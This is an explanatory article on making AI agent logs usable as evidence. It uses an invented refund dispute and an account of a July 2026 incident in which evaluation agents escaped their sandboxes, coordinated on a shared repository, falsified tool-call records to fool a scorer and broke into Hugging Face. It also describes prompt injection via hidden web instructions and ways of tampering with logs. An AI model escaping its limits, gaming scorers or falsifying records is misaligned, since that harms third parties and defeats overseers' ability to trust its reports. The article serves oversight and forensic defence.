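# Detection-ready telemetry for AI agent systems

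## What agent logs record and what they are needed to prove

An AI agent is an AI model in software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and send email. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, published by the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, gives completing a financial transaction on someone's behalf as an example of what an agent can do. An agent may take dozens of steps with nobody watching, and its logs are then often the only way to learn what it did, on whose authority it acted, and whether the safeguards around it worked.

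Telemetry is everything a system emits about its own operation. It includes logs, which are dated entries; metrics, which are numbers tracked over time, such as response time or error rate; and traces, which link the steps of one piece of work. In ordinary software, telemetry mostly serves the engineers who keep the software running. An agent's telemetry also has to serve people outside the engineering team, such as an auditor or a customer with a complaint.

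### One request, from model to payment

Suppose a customer opens a company's support chat and asks for a refund. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds the model's input from the company's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model has no direct connection to the account database or the bank. It returns text, which can include a tool call, a request to run an outside function. In this case, it first calls `lookup_account` with the customer's number. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model's next output is a call to `issue_refund`, with an amount and a destination. The harness passes this request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation. A last model call produces the reply to the customer. A run is everything from the customer's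 opening message to that reply, including any pauses.

A trace records the run as a tree. In the format that OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes, each timed operation gets a span, so there might be one for the whole run, one for each model call and one for each tool call. Every span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier, a start time and an end time. It also carries its parent's identifier, unless it is the root span, which has no parent. Developers can attach further attributes, such as an amount or an account number, but a span is valid without them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span type for model calls that generate a response or request a tool call. A good trace uses separate spans to record that the model requested a refund and that the harness executed one, because these are separate facts.

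An event is a single timestamped record of something that happened. According to OpenTelemetry, an event has no explicit duration, and nobody can tell from a single event how it relates to others. For example, a line reading "refund paid" in the payment service's log is an event. Nothing connects it to the agent run that caused it unless someone has arranged for the line to include the agent's trace identifier.

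### Runs that finish cleanly and break the rules

Each span also has a status, but no status value shows whether the agent had permission to make the request. OpenTelemetry allows three values (Unset, Error and Ok), and the default, Unset, means that the operation finished without an error. A payment service that receives a well-formed request with a valid credential will make the payment and return a success code, even if the agent didn't have permission to request it.

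Microsoft illustrates the gap with two cooperating agents. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page that contains hidden instructions and passes the text back as trusted input. The email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No component fails, so the usual health metrics stay normal and no alert fires.

That scenario is hypothetical, but *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often customer service agents reach the right result while violating company policy. The study ran three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. A judge model then checked each transcript against the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored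 as successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain.

The range includes false statements to customers and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions, and it gives small and large lapses equal weight. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models being tested. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags, but this check could not find violations that the judge had missed. Still, actions that broke policy were the largest group of GPT-5's errors in those cases, at 35%, and none of them were visible in a success score.

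### The disputed refund

The company with the support chat (an invented one) has a rule. Its agent may refund up to $200 alone, and above that a person must approve first. One afternoon the agent pays a refund of $420. The approval log for that day has an entry that reads "approved". A week later the owner of the customer account disputes the payment. The company pulls the trace:

```
trace 7c1e90
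span  parent  operation                   start     end       status
a1    -       run: support agent          14:02:07  14:03:09  Unset
b2    a1      model call                  14:02:07  14:02:11  Unset
c3    a1      tool call: lookup_account   14:02:11  14:02:12  Unset
d4    a1      model call                  14:02:12  14:02:17  Unset
e5    a1      tool call: issue_refund     14:03:04  14:03:05  Unset
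f6    a1      model call                  14:03:05  14:03:09  Unset
```

Nothing here is false, and an engineer who wanted to know why the reply took a minute would find it useful: 47 seconds passed between the second model call and the refund. On the dispute it settles almost nothing. It leaves open:

- how much the agent asked for and where the money went. The figure of $420 comes from the payment service, and nothing ties that payment to span e5;
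- who the principal was, meaning the person, service or agent identity under whose authority the refund went out, and whether the person in the chat had any right to act for the account;
- what happened in the 47 seconds. A person may have been reading a request, or the harness may have blocked a first attempt and let a second one through, or a queue may have been slow;
- what "approved" refers to. An approval is a recorded consent to a specific proposed action, and this entry names no action, amount or approver and does not show whether the consent came before the money moved;
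- whether any rule engine checked the refund, and under which version of the $200 rule. A record of that answer, with the version, would be a policy decision;
- whether anybody altered either record, or left something out.

The word "approved" in a log does not always settle a dispute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation under a user's name, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one that covers the email. The log therefore supports only the claim that the chat interface recorded a confirmation. The refund company's entry records even less, and that dispute cannot be settled until someone can link the approval, the rule and the payment.

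### Four uses, four questions

agent-axiom's *AI-Native Observability, Inventory Coverage, and Detection-Ready Telemetry* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook for practitioners, calls telemetry detection-ready when it is already usable for investigation, correlation, abuse detection and control verification. The refund shows how far apart these are.

Investigation means reconstructing what the agent did in a single run between the customer's first message and the payment, in what order, and on what information. Correlation means joining records that different systems wrote, for example by finding which line in the payment service's ledger and which entry in the approval log belong to that run.

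Abuse detection looks across many runs for a pattern that no single run reveals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could pay out the same sum in a series of small credits, each below the approval threshold. Detecting this requires checking whether the agent has paid anyone more than $200 in total through such credits.

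Control verification tests a claim about the safeguard itself, such as that a person approved every refund above $200 before the money moved. A single authenticated exception refutes that claim, but supporting it requires an account of every refund in the period. The company's statement that "a person approves large refunds" specifies none of the four things Zhao et al. require before the check begins: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can then be supported, contradicted or undecidable.

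### Debugging traces and evidence

A debugging trace helps someone who knows the system, can read its code and can run the task again. Evidence must be usable by a reader who has none of these advantages and may have reason to doubt the company that supplied it. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), such a reader must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

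They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps records, no amount of other logging makes the rule decidable. The refund rule depends on the refund amount, which the trace above doesn't record, so the company could collect a million such traces and still be unable to tell whether any refund exceeded the $200 limit.

Missing context causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, an agent sends an email after a policy check blocked an earlier version and a person approved the rewritten one. If the log holds only the sent email, a reader cannot distinguish a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. The refund trace has the same defect because it records nothing for 47 seconds.

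Tallam distinguishes logging from audit. Logging is output that developers choose to have their code emit, for people to read while fixing a fault. Audit produces records for someone who must judge what the system did, perhaps long afterwards and with access to only part of the material. In the proposed architecture, every agent action goes through one decision point, the "reasoning plane", which checks it against policy. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. Each decision produces one record containing the full chain of delegated authority, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, each plane's report on whether it did its part, identifiers of related records and a cryptographic seal. These records should have four properties, but support for them is uneven.

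Records should be structured by contract, meaning they all follow the same schema, an agreed set of field names, types and meanings. Any team can choose to do this, so no experiment is needed to show that it is possible.

The records should also be complete by construction, although this is still a design aim. The decision point cannot decide without producing a record, but an action that bypasses it leaves none. Tallam concedes that the architecture depends on agent software exposing seven intervention points, and that only one of them, just before a tool call takes effect, is universally available. Another limit applies to every architecture. Zhao et al. prove, under an explicit model, that supporting a claim of full logging requires an independent record, meaning one from a system the agent cannot change. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) builds on this result. For refunds, the payment service's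 ledger can be that record if every refund has to pass through it. The log's coverage can then be measured as the share of actual refunds for which the agent's log also holds the required records.

Tallam's reference implementation of tamper-evident logging detected all 2,000 test deletions once it included a periodic attestation of the newest record. Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions beforehand and writing tamper-evident records.

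The last and most ambitious property is reconstruction from partial information. Someone who holds only some of the records should still be able to put a bound on what the agent did. The bound must include everything the agent did, and it should tighten as more records turn up. In Tallam's test on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the bound never left out a real action, but a bound of "the agent may have done anything" would also pass that check. The result on tightening is unclear. By the paper's definition, more records should give an equal or smaller bound, yet Tallam reports that the test confirmed the property because the reconstruction "never shrank", which contradicts the definition unless the bound stayed the same. The implementation also simulated both the agents and the four enforcement planes, so the property has yet to be shown in live systems, though its definition is promising.

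### The working definition

agent-axiom's handbook turns all this into a shorter list. Detection-ready telemetry has unified identifiers, stable schemas, redaction rules and a retention policy. It also has linkage, so that a reader can get from a trace to the approvals, the policy decisions and the verifier results, which are the recorded judgements of tests, programs or models on whether a run met its requirements. The list is a practitioner's synthesis and has no experiment behind it, but it comes with a usable test. A trace that nobody can connect to an approval, to the principal behind the tool call and to a policy version may be fine for debugging and is weak as evidence. The refund trace fails on all three.

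People who write governance rules for agents call the same goal auditability, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The law requires somewhat less. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao et al. observe that Article 12 does not specify which records settle a given claim. The refund company already logs events automatically, but it still cannot tell the account owner whether anyone approved the $420.

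## What investigators could and could not establish after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The refund dispute concerns one run and one payment. After AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, investigators had to answer the same kinds of questions about hundreds of runs at once.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. But they shared Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software. Agents began leaving one another messages there, and on July 8 some of them reached the internet through it. Between July 11 and July 13, according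 to OpenAI, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own evaluation on July 20.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and concluded that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This account of the problem was largely correct. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

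The agents continued, and late on July 4 their traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders returned after an alert on July 5 and this time found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested administrator-level control of the server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with the known weaknesses fixed. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet again, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

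The July 5 response repaired a server but did not address the larger problem, that agents in separate runs were cooperating to get around their restrictions. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or understand why it mattered. Yet responders had found the board on June 27, and another internal team had seen an agent using one around May 26.

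The alert that led to the activity being stopped came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity services from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders connected the calls with ExploitGym and began stopping runs at 17:37. A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's table of key events lists no alerts between July 5 and July 19. The company learned of its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face while investigating the other attack, about a week after the intrusion had ended.

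### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system in which a language model separates real security signals from everyday noise, and correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. According to *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, correlation mattered because the agents' early probing produced only weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

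Investigators had a harder time working out what the agents had done. In a technical timeline from late July, Hugging Face reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. Most of the detail comes from the agents' own logs on an outside sandbox, a rented machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of those logs while shutting down the intrusion, then matched the actions against platform logs from its API and the machines that process datasets.

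Hugging Face obtained only some of the sandbox logs, so 17,600 actions is a minimum. The July 16 disclosure described a "full" log of more than 17,000 events, but the later wording more carefully refers to the actions that Hugging Face was able to recover. The agents also had administrator rights on the outside sandbox, so they could have altered or deleted its logs. The platform logs make the reconstruction more credible because they are closer to an independent record, though the agents gained high-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems too. Actions that appear only in the sandbox logs are known only from the agents' own records.

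Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from the same timeline, but together the attempts gradually opened a way in. A log of only successful actions would therefore have left out most of the search and most of the early chances to notice it.

Hugging Face could not answer some questions from its own records. On July 16 the company could not name the model behind the agents. It later inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, but outside reviewers who could read the agents' reasoning more often found a different main motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts.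 An AI model made these classifications, the reviewers had no time to check them in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A log of actions alone could not have separated the motives, because an agent might download the same files for either reason.

### How the two investigations met

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, while following up the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account the agents had used. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its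 own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The three matches differ in strength. Some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the public internet, and OpenAI treats the credential match only as a sign that the incidents might be the same. The agents also got into the outside storage account with an exposed credential, so someone else could in principle have used that account. The hostname is better evidence because it points to a particular server at OpenAI. Together, the three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

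They show that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but none of them identifies a run or links any of the 17,600 actions to the agent that took it. They had not been logged for this purpose. The investigations were connected because OpenAI happened to find the credentials and asked for them to be revoked.

### One credential, many agents

Even inside OpenAI, it was difficult to attribute activity to a single agent. By design, many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so the server's access records show the same user for all of them. An investigator can see that some workload wrote a file but can't tell from the credential which one did. Fifty agents that each tried something once look the same as one agent that tried it fifty times, and nobody can revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others.

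The refund company would have this problem if all its support agents used one key to the payment service. The service's ledger would show that "the support agent" paid $420, and the company would have to work out which run made the payment from its time and amount.

On July 10 an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. After that, any of several runs could have used the credentials, and Hugging Face's systems would have attributed the activity to the credentials' owners, who had no part in it.

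OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, but agents on the new message board still lacked reliable identities. They chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then started signing messages cryptographically, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents with public keys by the end of that day. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which run holds that key. OpenAI could have known this from the start if it had issued each agent a separate credential.

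### The METR and Redwood review

The reviewers were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and worked from the data OpenAI gave them.

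By the last visit, the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts. Each recorded one agent's reasoning and actions, and many were millions of tokens long. The reviewers also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. They pieced together about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 separate messages. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

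The earlier data were much less complete. During the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This is a coverage check, like comparing the refund company's ledger with its agents' logs. The results suggested that the transcripts held only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30%.

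OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every transcript from those days that mentioned the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The reviewers drew another 100 messages and repeated the check on the combined set:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
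| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the agent had posted the message after its transcript broke off, or in a stretch that a sandbox reset had wiped. Wijk and colleagues conclude from these results that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity.

With a sample of 100, a result of 93 has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, and the interval for a result of 99 starts just below 95%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a best estimate, and the true share could be somewhat lower. The check also covers only activity that left a message on the board, so it would not detect missing transcripts from an agent that joined the attack without posting. Agents could also write to the board, and the reviewers found some trying to edit or delete entries. They saw no attempt succeed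 but don't rule out that one did.

The fuller data changed the findings. The reviewers had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent it usually referred to had coordinated work by hundreds of others. From a set of transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion, they had been able to see many of the steps of the attack but not who was organising the work that led up to it.

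### Reading the logs with AI

Neither Hugging Face nor the reviewers could have read this much material by hand. Hugging Face says that its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. Its first attempt, using commercial models, failed because the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

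Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its analysis. SANS warns responders to expect "hallucinated artifacts at scale". The METR and Redwood reviewers report that their own analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents also made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. For example, an early search for deception missed the falsified records that the reviewers later found in dozens of transcripts.

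The choice of model was also a problem. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They saw no case of it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but six days was too short for people to read more than a thousand very long transcripts carefully.

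These limits also affect the completeness estimate, since an analysis agent did the matching. A false match would make the transcripts look more complete than they were, and a missed match would make them look less complete.

### Falsified records and OpenAI's assurance

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call records. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. As far as the agents' reasoning showed, they were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and the reviewers found little sign of attempts to mislead human investigators.

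One statement in OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

The reviewers' figure describes the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, while OpenAI's statement describes the logs that its automated graders and monitors use and covers only attempts that OpenAI noticed. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts and the agents could not influence them. Both can also be true if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it, since the reviewers found no successful case of that either. The second reading is much less reassuring, because a log can accurately record a false result, and a monitor that relies on it will then be wrong.

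OpenAI doesn't explain how the graders' and monitors' logs relate to the transcripts the reviewers received. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. So the published evidence doesn't show which reading is correct.

Few automated systems seem to have been reading these logs at the time. The reviewers understand that OpenAI's scorer for ExploitGym never examined transcripts, although the agents believed that it did. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding work than on research workloads such as this evaluation.

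Even a low rate of falsification means that investigators can't use a transcript alone to prove that a command ran or what it returned. The reviewers could compare the transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They found no evidence that agents had falsified that reasoning, and some agents wrote in it that their tests had worked, though future agents may be less open.

### Missing records and unread ones

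The lack of a reliable identity for each agent probably hindered the reviewers more than any other gap in the records. They had to search the transcripts to work out which agent had written what, and this became one of the main tasks of the investigation.

The lack of exact times limited the investigation almost as much. The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no time for any individual action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The reviewers estimated them instead. Their estimates were good enough for an hour-by-hour account of the attack but could be unreliable when the exact order of actions mattered. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified records before the agent whose method became popular did. The reviewers can't say why the earlier methods didn't spread, and one possible explanation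 they give is that their estimated times are wrong.

Most transcripts were also missing some activity. The reviewers estimate that resets alone removed 3% to 4% of what agents did after they found the message board, and other transcripts broke off early. The reviewers also had no record of why each run ended. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The reviewers suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know. A field recording why each run ended would have answered the question.

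The monitoring worked on June 27 and July 5, and responders found evidence of what the agents were doing, so none of these gaps explains why the attack went ahead. Staff let the evaluation continue after the first discovery. After the second, the company fixed the server and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The failure from July 8 to July 13 was different, because the agents' reasoning was in the transcripts but no alert reached anyone. In many cases, the agents wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it uses now would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it makes this claim in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate.

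Paging someone would also have been useless if that person had made the same decision as the on-call staff on June 27. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to shut evaluations down automatically when nobody responds.

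## Choosing where to record and protecting the record

A tool call passes through several systems before it takes effect, and each can keep a record. Records made close to the model show more about what the agent was trying to do, but those made further away are usually harder for the agent to alter. Hugging Face's most detailed logs of the July 2026 intrusion, for example, were also the ones the agents could have altered.

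### Five places to record a refund

The support agent's `issue_refund` call could leave a record in five places:

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent's stated reason and what it tells the customer | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent, and anyone whose text can influence it |
| Harness log | The model's request, the arguments, retries and the result returned to the model | Actions that bypass the harness | The team that runs the harness, and any agent that can write to the same machine |
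| Tool gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the credential and the result of any permission check | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system or network | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | Business meaning: an encrypted request to pay $4 looks much like one to pay $420 | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine or network |
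| Receiving service's audit log | The payment itself, with amount, destination, time and credential | The conversation, the reason and requests that never arrived | The service's operator |

Most teams rely on the harness log because it is the most detailed, but a harness can lose records without any attack. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) describes a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or one other reason, the logs from 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls, and nothing in those logs shows the gap. If the refund company's harness behaves the same way, an unlogged, refused first attempt could explain the 47 seconds before the $420 refund.

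A tool gateway is a separate service that checks and forwards tool calls. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that permissions should be checked at the moment of the call, when the identity, the requested action and the policy must all be available. A gateway can record all three together if the agent has no other way to reach the tool.

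Operating-system records matter most for agents that can run code, because a harness may log only the command "run cleanup.py" while the script deletes a thousand files. These records matter much less for a support agent with two fixed tools.

### Three record streams on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers three record streams that cover different parts of an agent run. CloudTrail, an audit log, records who called which function of AWS's own services and when. Model invocation logging, a feature of the Bedrock model service, can store the full input and output of each model call, but customers have to switch it on. The agent's software sends the third stream, agent telemetry, to AWS's monitoring service as traces like the one in the refund case.

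Suppose the refund company runs its agent on AWS and its payment service elsewhere. The model invocation log would contain the model's request for a $420 refund but not whether the harness carried it out. The telemetry would contain the harness's own record of carrying it out. CloudTrail could show that the harness started a refund function on AWS, if the company had enabled logging for that category of event. The company would still need the payment service's ledger to confirm that any money moved.

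The streams also differ in who writes them. AWS writes CloudTrail and the model invocation log, so a faulty harness can't change their entries as AWS creates them. The company's own software writes the telemetry, which is only as reliable as that software. An administrator of the company's AWS account can stop any of the three streams.

### Comparing the harness log with the payment ledger

The harness log and the payment ledger provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. The ledger can prove that $420 left the company, but with a shared credential it can't show which run requested the payment. The harness log can link the request to a run, though it can't prove that the payment happened. If the two records are separately controlled and match on amount, destination and time, both would have to contain the same error or forgery for the account to be false.

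To compare them, the company first chooses a period and a type of action. It exports every matching entry from both systems and pairs them, ideally by an identifier that both hold. It then examines what is left over on each side. Suppose the company has corrected its harness so that it records amounts and destinations, and one day's records look like this:

| Harness log | Payment ledger | Result |
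|---|---|---|
| $35 to card A, 10:14 | $35 to card A, 10:14 | Match |
| $60 to card B, 11:40 | No entry | Claimed but not done |
| No entry | $180 to card C, 16:22 | Done but not claimed |
| $90 to card D, 17:05 | $190 to card D, 17:05 | Amounts differ |

The $60 refund may have failed at the payment service, or it may appear in the next day's ledger. The harness may have been connected to a test system. Someone may also have falsified the result, as some agents did in the July 2026 incident. The company needs to check even if the cause is innocent, because the customer may be waiting for money that was never sent.

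The $180 payment is more worrying because money moved without any record of an agent's request. The harness may have lost an entry, an employee may have used the same credential, or an agent may have reached the payment service by another route. In a constructed case from Zhao et al., an agent's signed log passes verification with three emails in it, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Other people could use that account, so the agent may not have sent the fourth email. The mismatch shows where to investigate, but investigators could have identified the sender if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

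Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. They ran the agents in a sandbox that kept a separate ledger of all traffic between harness and model, as well as processes started and files changed. One check looked for ledger items missing from the harness log, and another looked for log items missing from the ledger. The researchers then altered copies of the logs by removing, changing or inventing one item in each.

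In a test with the rules fixed in advance, the two checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false flags had one harmless cause, a final tool result that the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions to the rules, one false flag remained.

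Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second record. On a similar set of 115 altered logs, the AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Each ledger entry should confirm only one claim, so one $50 refund payment should not confirm two separate entries that each claim $50. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their rules and asked it to insert false items that the comparison would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the log. They then allowed each ledger item to match only once, and every attempt in the next round failed.

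The two records must also get their facts independently. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing software test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false result as the log. The operating-system record revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had stored the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. A refund company would have a similar problem if its "independent" ledger only copied messages from the harness.

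### Storage outside the agent's reach

An agent shouldn't be able to change a record after its harness has written it. The simplest protection is to send each entry promptly to storage on another machine, under an account that the agent and its tools can't use. Until an entry leaves the agent's machine, anyone who controls that machine can change it.

The storage should be append-only, so writers can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones. AWS recommends this for agent audit trails, using its S3 storage service with Object Lock in Compliance mode. Even the account's root user can't delete or overwrite a locked file until its retention period ends.

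Writing to the log and reading it need separate permissions. The harness only needs to add entries, and investigators only need to read them. An agent that can read the log might find customer details or learn which actions trigger an alert. An investigator who can write to it could be accused of changing the evidence.

The credential for writing also needs protection, because append-only storage does not prevent someone who holds it from adding false entries. In their final set of runs, Dai and colleagues gave the two programs that wrote their ledger separate database accounts. They also confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, a program that records and forwards traffic. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

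These measures protect the log from the agent more than from the company. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an append-only log under the same control as the agent can show tampering but doesn't remove the need to trust its operator. That matters to the account owner in the refund dispute, who may suspect the company.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value. The same input always gives the same value, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte value.

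A hash chain links each event to everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is event number i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the inputs are joined together. The first calculation uses an agreed starting value, h_0. For four events from a refund, the chain would be:

```
h_1 = H(h_0 || e_1)    e_1: model requests refund of $420
h_2 = H(h_1 || e_2)    e_2: rule engine requires approval
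h_3 = H(h_2 || e_3)    e_3: harness sends refund request
h_4 = H(h_3 || e_4)    e_4: payment service confirms
```

Suppose an attacker changes $420 to $180 in the first event. A verifier recalculates h_1 and finds that it no longer matches the stored value. If the attacker replaces h_1 too, h_2 no longer matches, because h_1 was part of its input. To hide the edit, the attacker has to replace all four hashes.

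That is easy for anyone with write access to the whole log, because the hash function is public and a computer can recalculate millions of hashes quickly. Signing the hashes helps only if the attacker doesn't have the signing key, and the company that runs the log usually has it.

Deleting events from the end is easier still. If someone deletes e_3 and e_4 along with their hashes, the first two events still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that it was once longer.

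The remedy for both problems is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash and the event count, held by someone outside the company's control. If an auditor holds "4 events, h_4", the company must later produce four events that lead to that value. A shortened or rewritten log will fail this check. The checkpoint can't restore missing events or protect events added after it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, the verifier caught edits and deletions at every position except the last event. In this design, each event stores the hash of the one before it, so nothing stored the hash of the newest event. The attacker in the test also seems not to have recalculated later hashes, since doing so would have avoided detection at the other positions too.

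The chain alone also failed to detect a fork, in which a company keeps two versions of its history and shows a different one to each verifier. Each version is valid by itself. The full system caught all ten forks by comparing them with checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite.

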